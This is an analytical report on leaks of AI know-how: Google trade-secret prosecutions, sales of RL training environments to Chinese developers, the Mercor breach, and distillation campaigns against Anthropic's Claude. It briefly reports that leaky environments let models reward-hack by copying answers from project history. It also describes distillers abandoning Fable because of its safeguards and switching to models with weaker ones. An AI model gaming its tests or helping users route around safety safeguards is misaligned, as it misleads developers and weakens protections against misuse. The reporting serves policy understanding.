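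Meanwhile, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up, and he later founded another, Zhisuan. According to The Wire China, a business magazine, he presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing in November 2023. In his slides, he offered to copy Google's platform and upgrade it for Chinese conditions.

Google had noticed some of his uploads by early December. In a call with an investigator, Ding denied looking for another job. He also signed an affidavit that he had deleted any confidential files. The investigator closed the case without knowing about thousands of other pages he had uploaded. Ding was in China during the call, while an intern in California swiped Ding's badge to make it look as if he was at the office. Google discovered the other uploads only in late December, after an outsider told it about the presentation. FBI agents searched Ding's home on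 6 January 2024, a day before his flight to Beijing.

The defence argued that the documents were not trade secrets. More than 160,000 Google employees could open many of them, some had no confidentiality notice, and patents had already revealed part of the contents, as Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports. Prosecution experts said the documents would let Ding skip large parts of a design process that had taken Google over ten years, while a defence expert thought it very implausible that anyone could rebuild the system from them.

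In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, a more serious crime that requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors had pointed to his application to a Shanghai talent programme, in which he said he wanted to help China develop world-class computing. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence of this intent or knowledge, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), but the theft convictions stood. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes him calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

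Before sentencing, Ding's lawyers asked for three months of home confinement. According to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026), they argued that Google had lost nothing and cited the judge's finding that Ding had never used the documents to build a product. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, fined him $2,500 and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Ding has appealed.

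Of the four cases, this one came closest to a successful recovery. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent the files to anyone, and the FBI reached his devices before he left. If the outsider had kept quiet for another ten days, Ding would probably have been in Beijing with the files.

In October 2026 the State Department sanctioned Ding's company, Zhisuan, along with its backer, the Chinese investment firm MiraclePlus, and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. The sanctions bar Americans from buying significant amounts of the five entities' shares or bonds. According to VOA's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), the department accused all five of taking part in or supporting the theft. No court has found that MiraclePlus received Google's files, and prosecutors said that Ding had deceived the firm, partly by inventing a reference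 from a Google vice president. Sanctions can reach companies that American courts cannot, but here they required much less proof than a court would.

A second case from 2026 involves Iran, a more worrying destination. In February, prosecutors charged three engineers in Silicon Valley with stealing secrets about processor security and cryptography from Google and other companies. These are not AI models, but AI systems run on processors that need such protection. In the Justice Department's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*, prosecutors allege that one defendant signed a false affidavit after Google cut off her access in August 2023, and that she and her husband then spent months photographing screens of confidential material. They also allege that she took about 24 pictures of his work screen the night before the couple flew to Iran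 that December, and that a device linked to her opened the pictures there. The defendants are presumed innocent, and prosecutors have not named anyone in Iran who received the material. If the allegations are true, Google had already received one false affidavit that year when Ding signed his in December 2023.

### What a worker may take away

In August 2022 the chairman of the first start-up asked Ding to tell its engineers about Google's internal library and to say whether any confidentiality rules applied. Ding replied that the rules covered documents but not knowledge once a person had left the job, which was roughly half right.

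Courts in the United States and many other countries let employees use their general skill and experience in a new job, even when they gained it at the old employer's expense. But memorising a secret doesn't make it general skill, so an engineer who reproduces a confidential chip design from memory for a rival can be breaking the law. Judges must decide whether the information belongs to one firm or is what any capable person in the field would have learned. The answer is often unclear for the methods used to train a large AI model, because several companies may have discovered the same trick and kept it secret.

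Under the federal trade secret law of 2016, a judge cannot stop someone from taking a job merely because of what that person knows. This rule protects people from being tied to one employer for life, and most of those it protects are harmless. An older line of cases allows such orders. In 1995 a court barred a former PepsiCo manager from a job at a rival for several months, reasoning that he could not do it without drawing on PepsiCo's plans. California courts reject that approach, and the state, where many leading AI developers are based, also refuses to enforce most agreements not to compete.

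Proving a leak can also be difficult. The case against Ding depended on logs of what he had copied and uploaded. If he had remembered the important parts and explained them in a meeting, Google would have had no files to find. But experience at one company is sometimes less useful at another than employers fear. A recruiter told Ding that one Chinese company had doubts about him because Google had built so much of its own infrastructure that its engineers might not adapt elsewhere.

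### Late, abroad and in private

Google had difficulty catching Ding partly because it monitored so many file transfers. Its security staff testified that the monitoring software recorded six million uploads and downloads a day. A filter that wrongly flagged just one in 100,000 of these would produce 60 false alarms daily. Ding also pasted text into a notes program before exporting it, which removed the labels that the filter looked for.

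Even when an owner discovers a leak quickly, the people responsible may be out of reach. AMSC identified its leaker within months, but he later moved to Serbia, and the two Sinovel employees whom prosecutors accused of recruiting him lived in China. AMSC also complained to the Chinese government, which owned part of Sinovel, but AMSC's chief executive says nothing happened. The law firm Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About… The First Use of Economic Sanctions* presents the first sanctions for trade secret theft, announced in February 2026, as a response to this problem.

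Many disputes never produce a public judgment. Part of the dispute between AMSC and Sinovel was before the Beijing Arbitration Commission, a private tribunal, until the companies settled and withdrew those cases. They agreed to keep the terms confidential unless a law or stock exchange required disclosure, and to send any later dispute to arbitration in Hong Kong. The public can read the agreement because AMSC sells shares in the United States. The companies also promised to report the settlement to their governments within seven days, but a criminal case was already under way. If no prosecutor had been involved, two private companies could have settled the same dispute without any government learning that the code had leaked.

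### Whether convictions deter

Prosecutors usually defend these cases by saying that a conviction deters others. The argument is reasonable. An engineer who reads about Ding and decides not to copy a file does not appear in court records, so the benefit of a prosecution could be much larger than the sum it recovers.

The available evidence is thin. In 2013 an FBI official said that since 2008 economic espionage arrests had doubled, indictments had risen fivefold and convictions eightfold. These figures measure enforcement, and could have risen because of more thefts, more agents or better detection. Ding's messages are better evidence, but only about one person. Shortly before the Beijing presentation, he told an employee that he would not dare to go back to the United States for some time. He evidently understood the danger but went ahead anyway, then returned to California in December.

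The threat of punishment probably works better on established companies than on people like Ding. UMC had assets and important customers in the United States, so it had good reason to plead guilty, pay and cooperate. Research on other crimes generally finds that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. If that holds here, Google would gain more from comparing employees' badge records with the location of their laptops than from a longer sentence for Ding.

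Nobody can calculate that likelihood from court records, because a leak appears in them only if someone detected it, the owner reported it, and prosecutors thought they could win. The records therefore favour cases with conspicuous offenders. Sinovel ran the stolen code in machines that AMSC's engineers could inspect, and Ding advertised his plans from a stage. A recipient who used the knowledge privately, without selling a product or seeking investors, would be much less likely to appear. That description fits a weapons programme better than a turbine maker, so the absence of a proven malevolent third party from these four cases is only weak evidence that such leaks are rare.

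## Investigations of AI training-data sales

Those trade secret cases involved know-how that its owners wanted to keep. In 2026 journalists and market analysts reported that American companies were also selling AI know-how to Chinese developers under ordinary supply contracts. The sellers had made this material to sell, so no theft was needed. The reports rely on interviews, private communications and informed guesses rather than sworn evidence, and each makes a different claim.

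### The trade

*The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion*, by Palazzolo, describes companies that produce training data for AI models. They hire experts in fields such as medicine, law and software engineering, and build imitations of programs such as Salesforce and Excel. The American ones include Mercor, Surge AI, Turing and AfterQuery. Their contractors think up tasks, write the expected solutions and decide how to score a model's attempts.

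Developers need such material because reinforcement learning requires a steady supply of tasks, most of them new (Kourabi and Patel 2026). According to their analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built its flagship models on one underlying model, GPT-4o, for 18 months and improved them through further training alone.

The business has grown fast. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier, according to a report by The Information relayed in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). About 91% of the money came from AI model developers, and Mercor pays roughly two thirds of its revenue to contractors. Investors valued AfterQuery at $300 million in April 2026 and reportedly at $3.2 billion in September, according to *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷？* (硅谷101, 2026).

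Most sellers of environments are far smaller. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35, nearly all with fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. *The data industry is still immature*, a set of notes on Chinese developers, mentions reports that Anthropic and OpenAI spend over $1 million on a single environment.

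### How an environment carries know-how

Programming environments are in the greatest demand. To make one, a builder can start from a software project whose programmers once fixed a bug and added tests to check the fix. The builder undoes the fix, installs the code in an isolated system, and gives the AI model a description of the bug. The model reads and edits the code, and the environment then runs the tests. An attempt succeeds if the tests that used to fail now pass and the tests that used to pass still do.

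Nothing in that outline is secret, but part of the know-how lies in choosing the tasks. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a public research project that began with 450,000 proposed changes to software and ended with 21,336 usable tasks, fewer than 5%. Many of the rejected changes had vague descriptions or lacked suitable tests. Difficulty also matters, because a model learns little from a task that it always solves or never solves. A buyer of a finished set of tasks therefore gets the results of a long search without repeating it.

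Grading takes know-how too. If the builder forgets to remove the project's history, the model may find the programmers' fix there and copy it. Training then rewards the model for looking up answers. *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) reports that two thirds of the environments the Chinese company Xiaomi released with its MiMo v2.6 model had such leaks.

In fields without automatic tests, experts write scoring guides. For a tax return, an accountant might award a point for noticing a missing receipt and take away five for an invented deduction. The guide puts some of the accountant's tacit knowledge, which would normally take an apprenticeship to pass on, into a file that anyone can copy.

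Some of this knowledge comes from other companies. According to TechCrunch's *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won't share*, Mercor advertised for a start-up's founder or technology chief who "can authorize access to a substantial, production codebase". Mercor said a few technology chiefs had accepted, but it would not give details of their contracts. Kourabi and Patel believe that buyers are also acquiring failed start-ups for their private code, which they can turn into new tasks. A start-up's customers and former engineers may not know that its software is now used to train AI models.

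Mercor has published a result that gives some idea of what such data can do. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) describes a guide of 1 September in which Mercor said its specialists had prepared 1,928 tasks and used them to further train Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a model that the Chinese technology group Alibaba lets anyone download. On a separate test of 480 tasks, the share the model solved at the first attempt rose from 16.11% to 27.29%.

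On a test of that size, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about five percentage points, so the improvement is probably real. It is also large for training on fewer than 2,000 tasks. But Mercor was advertising its own product, and a model may do especially well on a test that resembles its training. The trained model still failed nearly three quarters of the test tasks. The result does not identify a buyer, because anyone can download Qwen and Mercor could have run the experiment without dealing with Alibaba.

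### Half a billion dollars a year

The business magazine Forbes made the broadest claim, reporting on 5 August 2026 that the six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk traces this figure to two data-labelling entrepreneurs, who based it on market-size estimates from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. Those executives could have known what their own companies were spending, but would probably have had to guess about the others. The entrepreneurs sell into this market, so a high estimate could help them impress investors.

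The estimate that Chinese developers spend $500 million a year covers data labelling in general as well as RL environments. EconoTimes points out that Forbes gave no separate figure for RL environments.

Other published figures allow a rough check of the $500 million figure. Roko's Basilisk says that AfterQuery has at least $50 million in recurring revenue from Chinese customers and that Mercor got about 2% of its second-quarter revenue from Chinese developers. Even if Mercor had earned all $614 million of its half-year revenue in the second quarter, 2% would be only about $12 million, or $49 million at an annual rate. To reach $500 million, Surge, Turing and other companies would have to earn about $400 million from China, unless AfterQuery's Chinese revenue is far above $50 million. Surge could account for a good part of that, since Kourabi and Patel put its revenue close to $1 billion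 a year, but it would have to depend on China much more than Mercor does. The $500 million may be right, but it is best treated as the industry's own guess.

### Nine names, and one identified sale

ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, published its investigation on 11 November. According to EconoTimes, ChinaTalk named nine companies in connection with work for Chinese developers: Mercor, Surge AI, Turing, AfterQuery, Abundant, Pareto, DeccanAI, Eaglepoint and Invisible. ChinaTalk said that the type of work and the strength of the evidence varied by company. Some of the nine may have sold only ordinary labelled data, not RL environments.

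The most specific finding came from ChinaTalk, which said that data it had reviewed indicated that Mercor sold software engineering environments to Alibaba. Forbes had earlier described communications suggesting purchases between Mercor and an Alibaba employee, but did not identify the goods. The accounts are consistent, but it is unclear whether they concern the same purchase.

Training environments for hacking or for work with dangerous organisms would worry a government more than environments for fixing software bugs. ChinaTalk raised the possibility that such environments had been sold, but said it had not established that the reported sales covered either subject. It also cautioned that training on programming does not necessarily make a model good at cyberattacks. The nearest thing to evidence is a request from Tencent, reported by Roko's Basilisk, for training data on finance, cybersecurity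 and self-improving AI systems. The request doesn't show that anyone supplied the data, and Tencent may have wanted the cybersecurity data to defend its own networks.

### Did the data improve Chinese models?

Kourabi and Patel go further than either investigation. In January 2026 they wrote that they believed Surge was selling to two Chinese developers, Moonshot and Z.ai, and that access to Surge's environments had "played a huge part" in improving Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6. They know the industry well and describe in detail how developers buy data, but they do not cite a contract, an invoice or a test to support these claims.

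In support, they argue that when a company advertises a model's new skill with spreadsheets or slides, the skill comes from additional RL training. That inference seems fair, but it doesn't show who made the training tasks. Their own article reports that DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 programming tasks that it extracted from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A developer with good engineers can evidently make a large training set without an American vendor, at least for programming.

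*The data industry is still immature* suggests that many Chinese developers prefer to produce their training data in-house. They reportedly find the vendors' quality rather poor, and their researchers spend a lot of time building environments by hand. ByteDance and Alibaba also have their own annotation teams. Chinese vendors supply environments too, but CMLKevin and Sun call these unreliable.

This preference may be fading. *中国AI最有权力的数据掌舵人* (Z Finance, 2026) reports that ByteDance has moved over the past year and a half from relying on its own data to buying on a large scale, and that in August it created a company-level department whose work includes finding and buying data. One reason was ByteDance's decision not to use distillation. A developer that gives up copying other companies' models needs another source of training material, and it can lawfully buy it. But it could buy from Chinese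 suppliers instead of American ones. In September, UniPat AI, a Chinese data start-up less than a year old, was reportedly about to raise $300 million, with Alibaba as the lead investor.

If Kourabi and Patel are right about Kimi and GLM, the know-how has also spread beyond the Chinese buyers. Moonshot and Z.ai published the weights of both models, so anyone who downloads them gets whatever skills the models learned from the environments, without seeing the environments or having a contract with the vendor. A malicious third party could therefore benefit from a data sale more easily by downloading a model than by buying the data. The danger is slight for tasks involving spreadsheets and slides, and it would be the same if the data had come from a Chinese vendor. It would be much more serious for tasks that involve finding weaknesses in computer systems, so the subject of an environment probably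 matters more than the buyer's nationality.

### Who owns the work

Vendors and developers do not normally publish their contracts, so outsiders have only general descriptions of the terms. Kourabi and Patel say that most environment vendors keep their products closed and supply them under exclusive contracts. According to EconoTimes, Forbes described standardised datasets that a vendor can offer to several buyers. ChinaTalk said that vendors may adapt or reuse environments. One vendor could do both, reserving its best work for a customer that pays extra for exclusivity and selling a standard package to everyone else.

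The word "exclusive" can also refer to very different promises. In a hypothetical example, a vendor builds a simulated accounting office for one developer, and a second developer asks for something similar. The first contract determines what the vendor may do for the second developer.

| First contract | What the vendor may offer the second developer |
|---|---|
| The vendor keeps ownership and grants a non-exclusive licence | The same files |
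| The licence is exclusive for one year | The same files after a year, and possibly a similar office before then |
| The vendor may not supply named competitors | The same files, if the second developer is not on the list |
| The first developer owns the files | A new accounting office, built with the same experience |
| The first developer owns the files, and the vendor may not do similar work for others | Nothing similar, as long as the promise lasts |

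If the contract doesn't address ownership, American copyright law generally leaves it with an independent contractor until the contractor transfers it in writing. Copyright protects the files but not the ideas or methods behind them, so a developer that owns every file could still see the vendor hire the same accountants to write new tasks on the same pattern. The developer's instructions might count as trade secrets, but the developer would have to show that the vendor had used them and not just its general skill. Courts face the same problem when engineers change employers. The last contract in the table avoids this difficulty, but a vendor would want a high price for it because it would be giving up its other customers in the field.

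Developers sometimes add to the know-how that vendors can take elsewhere. Kourabi and Patel say that Anthropic is often a new vendor's first customer and sometimes gives it tips on building environments. They think Anthropic wants many competing vendors, so that environments become a standard product and prices fall. Helping vendors this way makes sense for a buyer, but it also trains companies that need more customers, some of which will be Anthropic's competitors.

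Most environment vendors are too small for the threat of damages to deter them much, so the fear of losing business is probably more effective. Scale AI was one of the largest data vendors, with revenue above $1.4 billion in 2024, until Meta absorbed most of the company. Several other developers then largely stopped using Scale because they didn't want Meta to see which data they wanted most. They were unwilling to rely on Scale's confidentiality clauses, even though these may have been as strong as before.

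Exclusivity also does little to protect the public. To keep environments on a dangerous subject away from people who mean harm, a contract would need a separate limit on who may receive them, and that limit would have to continue after the exclusive period ended.

### The accusations against Mercor

A dispute over Mercor's sales of training data to Chinese customers became public in early December 2026. Куликова, in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, relays a Forbes report that the founders of two other data companies, micro1 and Scale AI, had criticised the sales. Mercor's chief executive confirmed that the company had Chinese customers and said they provided less than 1% of its revenue. He denied that Mercor had helped anyone copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

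Mercor admits that it sells training data to Chinese developers. According to the headline on Куликова's article, it also sells China the data of OpenAI and Anthropic, which would mean that it passed on work it did for those two customers. To check this, someone would have to compare the files Mercor delivered to its American and Chinese customers. They would also have to read the American contracts, because Mercor may have kept the right to reuse the files, in which case delivering identical files to both might not breach those contracts.

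The accusers have an interest in the outcome, because micro1 competes with Mercor and so does part of Scale. They could still be right, since people inside an industry are often the first to know what a competitor is doing. Mercor has just as much interest in denying the accusations. It puts the Chinese share of its revenue at less than 1%, down from the 2% reported for the second quarter, but its total revenue was growing quickly, so the share could have fallen without any fall in Chinese sales.

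This small share may grow. Mercor had already hired a manager for Asia, according to Roko's Basilisk. Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that the company intends to open an office there in 2027 to win more customers, including Chinese developers. He heard this from two people with knowledge of the plan in the weeks before the quarrel.

None of the reports shows that the sales were unlawful. Dagher, who wants the government to stop them, complains that policymakers "completely ignore" data providers, which suggests that he sees a gap in enforcement or policy more than widespread crime. The reports also don't show that a malevolent third party received the data. The reported customers are large, well-known technology companies, and the one purchase that ChinaTalk described in any detail was for software engineering. The main argument against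 the sales is that they help American developers' competitors, and perhaps a rival state, catch up. That may be a good reason to restrict them, but it differs from the concern about nerve agents or centrifuges.

### The breach of March 2026

Mercor also lost control of some of its information without selling it. On 30 March a hacking group called Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen four terabytes of data from the company. According to Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, the stolen data allegedly included candidates' profiles, video interviews with experts, source code and other proprietary information. The hackers reportedly offered it for $1 million without exclusivity, so several buyers could have had copies. Mercor was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day to produce such data.

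The value of the stolen files is unknown. Four terabytes is a lot of text but not much video, and Kannegieter notes that it is unclear how much of the material was training data or process information and how much was personal details about the experts. He expects Chinese developers to try to obtain the data, based on their past conduct, but doesn't show that any of them did.

Mercor's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, and newer developers such as Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab. They had reason to worry whatever the hackers found, because anyone who could read all their orders would know what several competing developers considered their models' weaknesses, which the developers could not find out about one another. Meta, another customer, suspended its contracts within days, reportedly because it feared that the hackers had exposed secrets about how developers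 build their models.

A developer with an excellent confidentiality agreement with Mercor could still have suffered from the break-in. 茄子 calls it a supply-chain attack, in which intruders get in through software or services that the victim obtains from someone else. A developer's secrets can therefore depend on the security of its supplier's supplier, a company with which it has no contract. A criminal group that sells to any paying buyer is also less likely than Mercor to ask how the buyer will use the data.

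Mercor had not won Meta back by July, but it was still growing. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that it bought Deeptune that month, a builder of RL environments in which Mercor's chief executive had invested. By November investors had put in another $750 million and valued Mercor at $20 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Mercor's $20 Billion Valuation Lifts Each Founder's Estimated Wealth to $4.2 Billion* (2026). That was twice its value before the breach. Losing a large customer must have hurt, but the commercial consequences were mild for a supplier whose failure may have exposed several developers at once. Buying Deeptune also made more of the industry's know-how depend on Mercor's security.

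## Terms of service and model licences in use

Mercor can negotiate with each of its customers, but the AI developers that buy from it sell their own models to millions of people, most of whom click to accept a standard contract without reading it. These contracts contain strong prohibitions, and the developers' reports from 2026 describe in unusual detail how people broke them.

### What the terms forbid

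OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid customers from using their hosted models to develop competing ones. But customers can generally use the models' answers to train something that does not compete, such as a spam filter, and OpenAI and Anthropic give customers whatever rights exist in those answers.

All three companies also refuse to serve some countries, including mainland China, Russia and Iran. Since September 2025, Anthropic's terms have also excluded any company that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by businesses from countries it does not serve. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives national security as the reason for turning away Chinese firms' subsidiaries abroad.

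OpenAI and Google are less strict about ownership. 台灣產經新聞網's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that both companies supply the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three groups as having alleged links to the Chinese military. Export rules did not forbid the sales, so Alibaba could lawfully buy from OpenAI and Google even though a third American developer refused to sell to it. OpenAI said it bans access from inside China but lets some companies with Chinese owners use its services from permitted places.

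### The distillation campaigns

Anthropic has published the most figures on distillation of its models. It gave a first count in February 2026 and sent US lawmakers a second in June, which *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes. In September it published a third in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026), where it accused seven Chinese developers of distillation.

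| Accused developer | Period | Exchanges alleged | Accounts alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Up to February 2026 | Over 16 million | About 24,000 |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | About 25,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two main groups |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
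| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No figure |
| Zhipu, also called Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one operation |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

The two Alibaba counts overlap, so they cannot be added together. The seven developers also include SenseTime and MiniMax, for which the September report has no totals.

An exchange is much smaller than a conversation, and a programming agent may send dozens of requests to finish one task. At the peak, Alibaba's operators sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of fewer than 860 per account. A busy programmer running several agents could plausibly send that many.

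Anthropic therefore relied on patterns across accounts, since a request for a careful data analysis looks harmless until hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of near-copies. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and synchronised their requests. Anthropic used request metadata to trace the activity to particular DeepSeek researchers, and in Moonshot's case the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's activity before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

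The accused mostly reached Claude, Anthropic's model, through resellers that opened accounts under false identities or used stolen payment details and passwords. They wanted the model's step-by-step reasoning as well as its answers, because a student model learns more when it is trained on both. According to Anthropic, Alibaba also used Claude to help build RL environments and improve model designs, and Zhipu used it to write tasks and grade answers. This is close to the technical assistance that the Bucy task force ranked above documents, although here a model provided it instead of people.

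Anthropic also found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had sometimes passed customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers. Over ten days Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests, and its customers saw Claude's answers under the name of Moonshot's model, Kimi. One customer, who Anthropic thinks probably belonged to the Chinese military, had uploaded surveillance records of one person from a system of hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. DeepSeek relayed working passwords for a Russian government database. If Anthropic is right, these customers' secrets reached an American company under a contract the customers did not know about. Chinese and Russian officials had more reason to fear this onward transfer than American officials did.

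Anthropic says it has high confidence in these attributions. But it competes with the companies it accuses and has not published the underlying logs, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust.

### The American government's version

In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that Moonshot had distilled Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, to develop Kimi K3 (quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic's leading frontier*, 2026). In September the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI said in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The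 agencies described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy.

The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But R1 came out in January 2025, months before either American model, so at most they could have helped with later versions. The agencies also list GPT-oss-20b among Moonshot's sources, but OpenAI had published that model's weights under a licence that allows people to train other models on its output.

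The agencies' claim that Moonshot took significant data from Fable is harder to assess. Anthropic says most of the requests Moonshot relayed went to Opus, an older line of models, and the one attempt on Fable it describes in detail was by Zhipu. Officials may have had other intelligence, or information that Anthropic chose not to publish.

### Replies and doubts

The Chinese government has answered these accusations more fully than the companies have. The six firms did not immediately respond to requests for comment on the agencies' statement, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models*. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) notes that Alibaba also did not immediately respond to Anthropic's September report. China's foreign ministry attributed the country's progress to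 self-reliance, but The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* points out that this did not answer the allegations against each company.

In July, China's Ministry of Commerce argued in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026) that the accusers had ignored how soon Chinese models follow American ones. The timing is some evidence against the idea that Kimi K3 is a copy of Fable, since Moonshot released K3 only about two weeks after Anthropic had regained permission to offer Fable widely. But distillation can happen late in training, and MiniMax's switch within 24 hours suggests that a developer can start distilling a new model very quickly.

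The ministry also said that American companies distil Chinese models, and at least one has. The American developer Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to produce early training data for its Inkling model, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). The technique is the same, but Moonshot had published Kimi K2.5 for others to use, whereas Anthropic had refused Moonshot access. In *The Distillation Panic* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert similarly objects that the phrase "distillation attacks" lumps a standard training method together with false identities and broken terms. He worries that the resulting laws will hurt American companies that build on Chinese models.

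In September, China's Ministry of Commerce called broad geographic limits in user agreements unfair and accused the United States of endorsing them (*Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory*, 2026). The limits are a reasonable subject for complaint, but the ministry's objection does not show that the companies kept to the agreements. It does suggest that a Chinese court might be reluctant to enforce them.

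Independent writers doubt the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that answers from a leading model give a new one a very good start in reasoning, but argues that Chinese developers would not slow down much without them. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* expects that losing access would be a temporary setback, worse for independent developers than for large technology groups with their own data. Chinese developers can also distill from other models now. Lambert notes in *How distillation is used today* that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have become strong enough to replace Claude or GPT for this purpose.

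The volume of text is weak evidence of how much distillation helped. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges held 1,000 tokens, the total would be about 150 billion, roughly 1% of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek trained V3. But a small amount of material late in training can have a large effect, as Mercor's experiment with fewer than 2,000 tasks suggested. Anthropic says its own research found large gains from fewer exchanges than the Chinese developers collected, though it gives no figures. Distillation most likely saved these developers considerable time and money on particular skills, but they could probably have built competitive models without it. A better test would be whether their progress slows once access becomes harder.

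### Closing accounts, suing, and asking the state to act

A developer can close an account at once, without proving anything to a court. This is an advantage over the licensor of a secret process, but the effect of a closure often doesn't last. When Anthropic banned the first large group of accounts used by Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second. DeepSeek and Moonshot, which Anthropic had exposed in February, appeared again in September with far higher counts. Better detection may explain some of the increase, but the February bans did not end their campaigns.

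Technical limits worked better in one case. Zhipu tried to extract hacking skills from Fable but gave up because Anthropic's safeguards kept spoiling the results. The skills were still available elsewhere, however, and Zhipu's staff turned to an older Claude model and another American developer's best model because they thought the safeguards there were weaker.

The resellers survive partly because they have customers besides distillers. Uren describes a grey market that also serves Chinese students, professors and programmers, at prices as much as 70% to 90% below the official ones. Resellers can charge so little partly because they sell records of their customers' exchanges to model developers. The ban on ordinary Chinese users therefore creates some of the demand that keeps the resellers in business, and they in turn supply the distillers.

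To sue for breach of contract, the developer has to show that the defendant accepted its terms, but the name on the account may be false, and the real user may have dealt only with a reseller. SenseTime bought some of its transcripts from data vendors, and someone who buys a transcript has not thereby agreed to the developer's terms. Copyright helps little, because American law does not protect machine-written text without enough human authorship. Trade secret law may help more. In 2020 a US appeals court held that using a bot to copy insurance quotes in bulk could be improper even though anyone could look up a single quote. Courts have not settled whether that reasoning would protect a model's answers.

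Alibaba at least has assets that an American court could reach. Anthropic reminded lawmakers that Alibaba's shares trade in New York and that it does business in the United States. In the deterrence condition, A is large, and the difficulty is with p and D. Anthropic would have to prove its loss and probably explain in court how it traces accounts, which would help the next distiller. Anthropic's reports on distillation describe bans and shared intelligence but no lawsuits.

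Developers have also asked the government for help, with mixed results. In April the White House promised to share information, develop best practices and explore ways to hold foreign distillers accountable, which Uren found underwhelming. In June officials planned to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on the Entity List but held back to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. The June order on access to Anthropic's two most advanced models stopped almost everyone from using them, which probably also prevented anyone from distilling them.

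China has threatened countermeasures if the United States punishes its companies over distillation, but the pressure on them still increased in the autumn. The Information's November article *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the US government and American developers clamping down together on methods that Chinese companies had long relied on. It is too early to tell how much these measures have reduced distillation.

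### Licences for models that anyone can download

A developer that publishes a model's weights usually attaches a licence that lets people copy and change the model on certain conditions, which can include a list of forbidden uses. Meta's policy for Llama 2, which it released in 2023, banned military use, nuclear applications and espionage. Anyone who passed the model on had to include the licence, so that the next holder would receive the model on the same terms. If a user broke the terms, Meta could end the licence, and the user then had to delete the model.

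Every step of this depends on the user's cooperation. The model runs on the user's own computer and sends Meta no record of what it does. Meta doesn't know where all the copies are and cannot check whether anyone has deleted one. It faced this problem with the first Llama model, which it gave only to approved researchers in February 2023. Within about a week, someone had posted the weights publicly. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but it could not delete the ones people had already downloaded.

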